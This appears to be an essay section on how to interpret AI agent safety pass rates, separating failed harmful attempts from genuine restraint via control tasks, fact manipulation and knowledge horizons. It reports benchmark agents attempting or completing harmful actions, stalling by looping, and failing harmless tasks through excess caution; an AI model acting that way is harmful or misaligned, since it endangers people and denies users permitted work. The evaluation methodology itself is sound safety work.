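A model can pass a safety test because it tried to cause harm and failed. For someone deciding whether to use a product exactly as evaluators tested it, the overall rate of harm matters more than the reason the model passed, as long as the test resembles real use, because a failed attempt leaves people unharmed. The reason becomes important when people apply the result to a newer model, a longer reasoning time or a product with better tools, since any of these could enable the model to succeed.

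*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) shows how an agent's inability can improve its safety result. The researchers tested agents that operate a phone and sorted their responses into safe actions, unsafe actions and failures to do anything relevant. They then removed the screenshots the agents relied on.

| Average result | With screenshots | Without screenshots |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe action | 13.0% | 4.1% |
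| No relevant action | 35.3% | 77.0% |
| Safe action (the remainder) | 51.7% | 18.9% |
| Safe share of relevant actions | About 80% | About 82% |

On a test that counted only unsafe actions, the agents' pass rate would have risen from 87.0% to 95.9% because they could no longer see the screen. But their choices hardly improved, since about four in five of their relevant actions were safe whether or not they could see the screen.

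This kind of protection can disappear even when the model stays the same. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) tested coding agents on tasks with physical consequences, and none of them refused any task. GPT-6 Astra reached an unsafe result in 72.22% of episodes at low reasoning effort and 94.29% at high effort. Judging by the percentages, each setting probably had only about 35 episodes, so the size of the increase is uncertain. But because the model refused nothing at either setting, its safe episodes at low effort are poor evidence of restraint.

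### Separating attempts from successes

For a test that counts completed harm, the pass rate depends on how often the model attempts the harm and how often its attempts succeed. If a model attempts A of N items and completes the harm in H of them, its attempt rate is A ÷ N and its success rate when attempting is H ÷ A. Multiplying the two gives H ÷ N, the share of items that end in harm. Every other item is a pass, so

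pass rate = 1 − (attempt rate × success rate when attempting)

The two invented models below show why the pass rate alone can mislead.

| Model | Attempt rate | Success rate when attempting | Completed harm | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 90% | 9% | 91% |
| B | 40% | 15% | 6% | 94% |

Model B has the higher pass rate even though it attempts harm four times as often, because most of its attempts fail. If a later version of B attempted harm just as often, but its attempts succeeded as often as A's, it would complete the harm on 36% of items and its pass rate would fall to 64%. Its pass rate would drop below A's well before that, once more than 22.5% of its attempts succeeded.

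The success rate depends on more than skill. A model might attempt only the easiest items, which would make it look more skilful than it is. The test environment can also stop an attempt. In one condition of *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), Llama 3.1 attempted a prohibited action in 82% of cases and completed it in 41%. The paper attributes the gap to external controls, such as permission checks, that blocked half of the attempts. The model's pass rate would be 59% if only completed actions counted as failures and 18% if every attempt did.

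The formula does not fit tests that score refusal alone. On those tests, a model fails an item if it complies, however poor its work is, so its success rate doesn't affect its score. If A and B refuse every item they don't attempt, they will score 90% and 60%, and the ranking will reverse. Applying the formula to these scores would correct for failed attempts that the test had already counted against the model.

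### What capability scores can add

Evaluators could try to rule out a lack of skill by checking the model's general capability score. This is reasonable up to a point, because models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) measured how closely scores on capability tests correlate with each other and with scores on safety tests.

They collected 26 chat models' scores on 12 capability tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. After putting the scores on a common scale, they used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination that varied most between models. This combination accounted for 70.8% of the variation in all the scores, and they used each model's value on it as its capability score. They then calculated the rank correlation between capability scores and results on each safety test,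 scored so that higher always meant safer.

| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Its decisions show little bias between groups | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists prompts designed to defeat its safeguards | −31.4% |
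| Sycophancy | It does not simply repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge that could help to make weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks in the study correlated strongly with capability. Ren and colleagues warn that a developer could use such scores to present a more capable model as a safer one, a practice they call "safetywashing".

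The negative correlations matter just as much for reading a pass rate. On WMDP, a model gets a better safety score by answering fewer questions correctly, so the weakest models appear safest. This scoring is appropriate for a test of dangerous knowledge, but it does not measure whether a model that had the knowledge would withhold it.

A correlation across models cannot explain why a particular model passed a particular item. Ren and colleagues also point out that a low correlation does not make a test good, since a test with random answers would have a low correlation too.

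The correlations can also change as new models appear. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a correlation of −0.45 between capability and its misalignment measure across 21 models, but −0.16 after adding 19 newer ones. Models with similar capability scores differed in safety depending on their developer, which suggests that developers' choices matter as well as capability. Floor and ceiling effects can hide such differences. On one set of harmful requests, 11 of 22 models refused everything, so the test could not rank those 11 against each other.

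*PropensityBench* (2025), which tests what models tend to do under pressure, likewise reports that general capability is largely separate from safety. This is a good reason to measure restraint directly instead of estimating it from a capability score.

General scores are also too broad to show whether a model had the skill for one item. Ren and colleagues found an average correlation of 67.5% between two capability tests, so a model could be good at mathematics and poor at operating a browser. A low score doesn't always mean a lack of skill either. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) found that models with similar capabilities performed differently because of tendencies such as risk aversion.

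### Matched control tasks

A matched control task gives more direct evidence of skill than a general score. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) pairs each of its 110 harmful tasks, which span 11 categories, with a harmless counterpart. One harmful task is to order a fake passport by email, and its counterpart is to email a consular office to report a lost passport. Both require the agent to find the right contact and send a message with the correct details.

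The scoring separates willingness from skill in three ways. Graders give partial credit for each required step, such as using the tools in the right order, so a clumsy attempt scores lower than a competent one. A language model separately checks for refusals, including those that come after the agent has used some tools. Researchers can also average the scores on only the tasks the agent did not refuse. The tools are simulated, which makes the tasks safer to run but easier than real ones.

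Comparing an item with its control narrows down the possible reasons for a pass.

| Result on the harmful item | Result on the control task | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Completed | Restraint |
| Refusal | Refusal | Excessive caution |
| Refusal | Tried and failed | Willing to refuse, but perhaps unable to cause the harm |
| Tried and failed | Tried and failed | Lack of skill |
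| Tried and failed | Completed | An imperfect match, a safeguard in the environment or chance |

*SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, using harmful tasks and harmless twins of them. The open-weight and flagship models, apart from UI-TARS-1.5, completed 91.8% to 99.6% of the twins. They carried out the harmful tasks 70.9% to 91.6% of the time without extended reasoning and 17.5% to 51.9% of the time with it. These models had the skill, so their safe results with reasoning are more likely to reflect restraint. UI-TARS-1.5 completed only 60.0% of its twins, so some of its safe results probably reflect inability.

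The comparison matters most for GPT-6.1 Sol. At high reasoning effort, it carried out the harm in only 0.2% of runs, but in 93% of runs it looped until it reached the step limit. At low effort, its harm rate was higher, at 3.6%, but it completed 83.6% of the harmless twins, so the low-effort result is much better evidence of restraint.

One failed control task is weak evidence that a model lacks the skill an item requires. *SafeArena* (2025) paired safe and harmful tasks for agents that use websites, and two models, Llama 3.2 90B and Qwen-2-VL-72B, completed more of the harmful tasks than the safe ones. The paper attributes this to small changes in a request, which can trigger an agent's common errors. Using several controls for each item would be more reliable.

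An agent can also fail a control because it is too cautious. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents that includes harmless twins of its tasks, warns that an agent can fail the same check by refusing a harmless task or by lacking the skill to do it. Evaluators therefore need to read or classify the response as well as record whether the agent finished.

### Controlling the facts

Evaluators can also keep the request the same and change the facts. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) did this with agents in simulated companies, where the circumstances determined whether a request was authorised. The agents completed 89.5% of the tasks when the action was legitimate, but took harmful actions in only 3.8% of runs when it was unauthorised. Neither a general lack of skill nor indiscriminate refusal can explain the difference, because the agents completed most of the legitimate tasks.

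In a related comparison on 27 tasks, the researchers hid the evidence about authorisation. The agents then took the restricted action in 10.3% of runs, compared with 89.1% when they could see that they had permission. This result qualifies the argument at the start of the section, because a model without a crucial fact can still behave well if it notices the gap and stops. Stopping shows caution under uncertainty, but evaluators would still need to supply the fact to learn how the model behaves when it knows the action is harmful.

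The same method works for recent facts. Evaluators can give a model an item closed-book, then repeat it with the newer fact in the prompt. If the response goes from safe to harmful, the first response was probably safe because the model didn't know the fact. If it goes from unsafe to safe, the model probably failed the first time because its information was old.

The position of the added fact can affect the result. In *SEAM*, adding one sentence about the hazard to the user's instruction cut harmful actions to between 1.1% and 22.0% for every general model. A warning inside a long document might have had less effect, so evaluators should report where they put the fact.

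### Capability without recent knowledge

A capability score cannot substitute for a knowledge horizon, because a model can reason well with old knowledge. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026 with a declared cutoff of January 2025. Murphy (2026) used it in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* to predict the answers to 400 questions set in October and November 2025, at least nine months after that cutoff. The system could search for information available at the time of each question.

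Murphy scored the predictions from 0 to 100, where always giving a probability of 50% earns a score of 50. The system built on Gemini scored 73.3, a statistically significant improvement over the 69.9 scored by a simple baseline that used market prices and past frequencies. Some of the system's accuracy came from market prices in its prompts, and Murphy cautions that later information may leak in despite declared cutoffs and date filters. Still, the result is good evidence that a model with an old cutoff can use newer material well.

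The opposite objection is that outdated knowledge might also weaken a model's skills, in which case the horizon would reflect more than missing facts. The main evidence comes from *Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2024). Its test, Daily Oracle, turns each day's news into questions about what will happen. Models answered 31,510 questions about events from January 2020 to December 2024. The table shows their average accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, where guessing would score 25%.

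| Model | Declared cutoff | 2020 events | 2022 events | 2024 events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | 76.9% | 74.3% | 61.8% |
| GPT-4 | April 2023 | 70.6% | 66.8% | 51.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | March 2023 | 52.4% | 50.7% | 47.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | September 2021 | 50.3% | 44.4% | 43.1% |

A capability score can depend heavily on the dates of the questions. GPT-4 leads Llama 3 8B by 18 percentage points on events from 2020 but by less than 5 on events from 2024. Scores on the 2020 events reflect recall as well as forecasting, and recall contributes less to scores on the 2024 events.

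A model's willingness to answer also affects these scores. Dai and colleagues count refusals as wrong answers, and Mixtral-8x7B's accuracy on true/false questions fell from 57.8% for 2020 to 36.0% for 2024, below the score of about 50% expected from random guessing.

The researchers also gave models the article that contained each answer. Accuracy rose to around 90% for the best models, but in most cases it still declined for later articles. Dai and colleagues suggest that the models had an outdated sense of how people write and what they write about. Later articles may also have produced harder questions, and the study has no separate control for difficulty. The earnings experiment by Li and colleagues, which used an older model as a control, found no significant loss of forecasting skill. For now, the horizon is much better evidence of missing facts than of weaker reasoning.

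### Splitting the pass rate by date

Evaluators who know two models' horizons can check whether missing facts explain the difference between the models' pass rates. Suppose they test models C and D on 200 safety items. Of these, 150 rely on facts from before both horizons, and 50 rely on facts from after C's horizon but before D's.

| Model | Facts from before both horizons | Facts from between the horizons | All items |
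|---|---|---|---|
| C | 141 of 150 (94%) | 25 of 50 (50%) | 166 of 200 (83%) |
| D | 132 of 150 (88%) | 43 of 50 (86%) | 175 of 200 (87.5%) |

D has the higher pass rate overall, but C does better on the facts that both models could have learned. The overall ranking depends on the share of newer items in the test. At these pass rates, D leads only if newer items make up more than a seventh of the test, and here they make up a quarter.

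The reversal is inconclusive. If we treat the two results on the older items as separate samples, the difference is 6 percentage points with a 95% margin of error of about 6.4, so the models could be equally safe on these items. The overall difference of 4.5 points is also within its margin of about 6.9. Only the 36-point gap on the newer items is clearly larger than its margin of about 17.

Both models answered the same items, so item-level results could settle the matter. C failed 9 of the older items and D failed 18. If D failed all 9 that C failed, every item on which they differed would favour C, and a split that one-sided would occur by chance about 0.4% of the time. If they failed entirely different items, the figure would be about 12%. Murphy compares forecasting systems question by question for a similar reason, having found that differences in question difficulty accounted for 62%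 of the variation in performance.

C's lower pass rate on the newer items could be due to missing facts or to a skill that those items require and C lacks. Rerunning those items with the facts supplied would help show which. If C then passed about 94% of them, as it did the older items, missing facts would explain most of its failures. The split should also separate the different kinds of date-dependent item, since a missing fact can cause a failure on one kind and a pass on another.

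The dividing date is rarely exact. Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy on financial facts declines from October 2025 to June 2026, so items about facts from those months belong in neither group. Evaluators should also use a subject-specific horizon where they have one.

### What an evaluation should report

Running each item only once can miss unreliable behaviour. *BARC-Bench* (2026) gives agents five attempts at each task and classifies every attempt as a safe completion, a deferral to the user or an unsafe action. It reports the share of tasks on which all five attempts were safe. If a model has an independent 94% chance of behaving safely on each attempt, it will be safe on all five for only about 73% of tasks (0.94⁵).

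To let readers judge what a safety pass rate means, an evaluation should report:

- what counts as a failure (completed harm, any attempt or any reply other than a refusal) and whether the prompts tried to defeat the model's safeguards
- separate totals for refusals, requests for clarification, safe completions, failed attempts and completed harm
- results on matched control tasks, item by item, and the refusal rate on similar harmless requests
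- the model's release date and its knowledge horizon for the relevant subject, with the start and end of the decline and a range for each
- pass rates for items from before and after the horizon, with the number of items and the margins of error
- results with newer facts supplied and, if the product can search, with search on and off
- the number of attempts at each item and the share of items on which every attempt was safe
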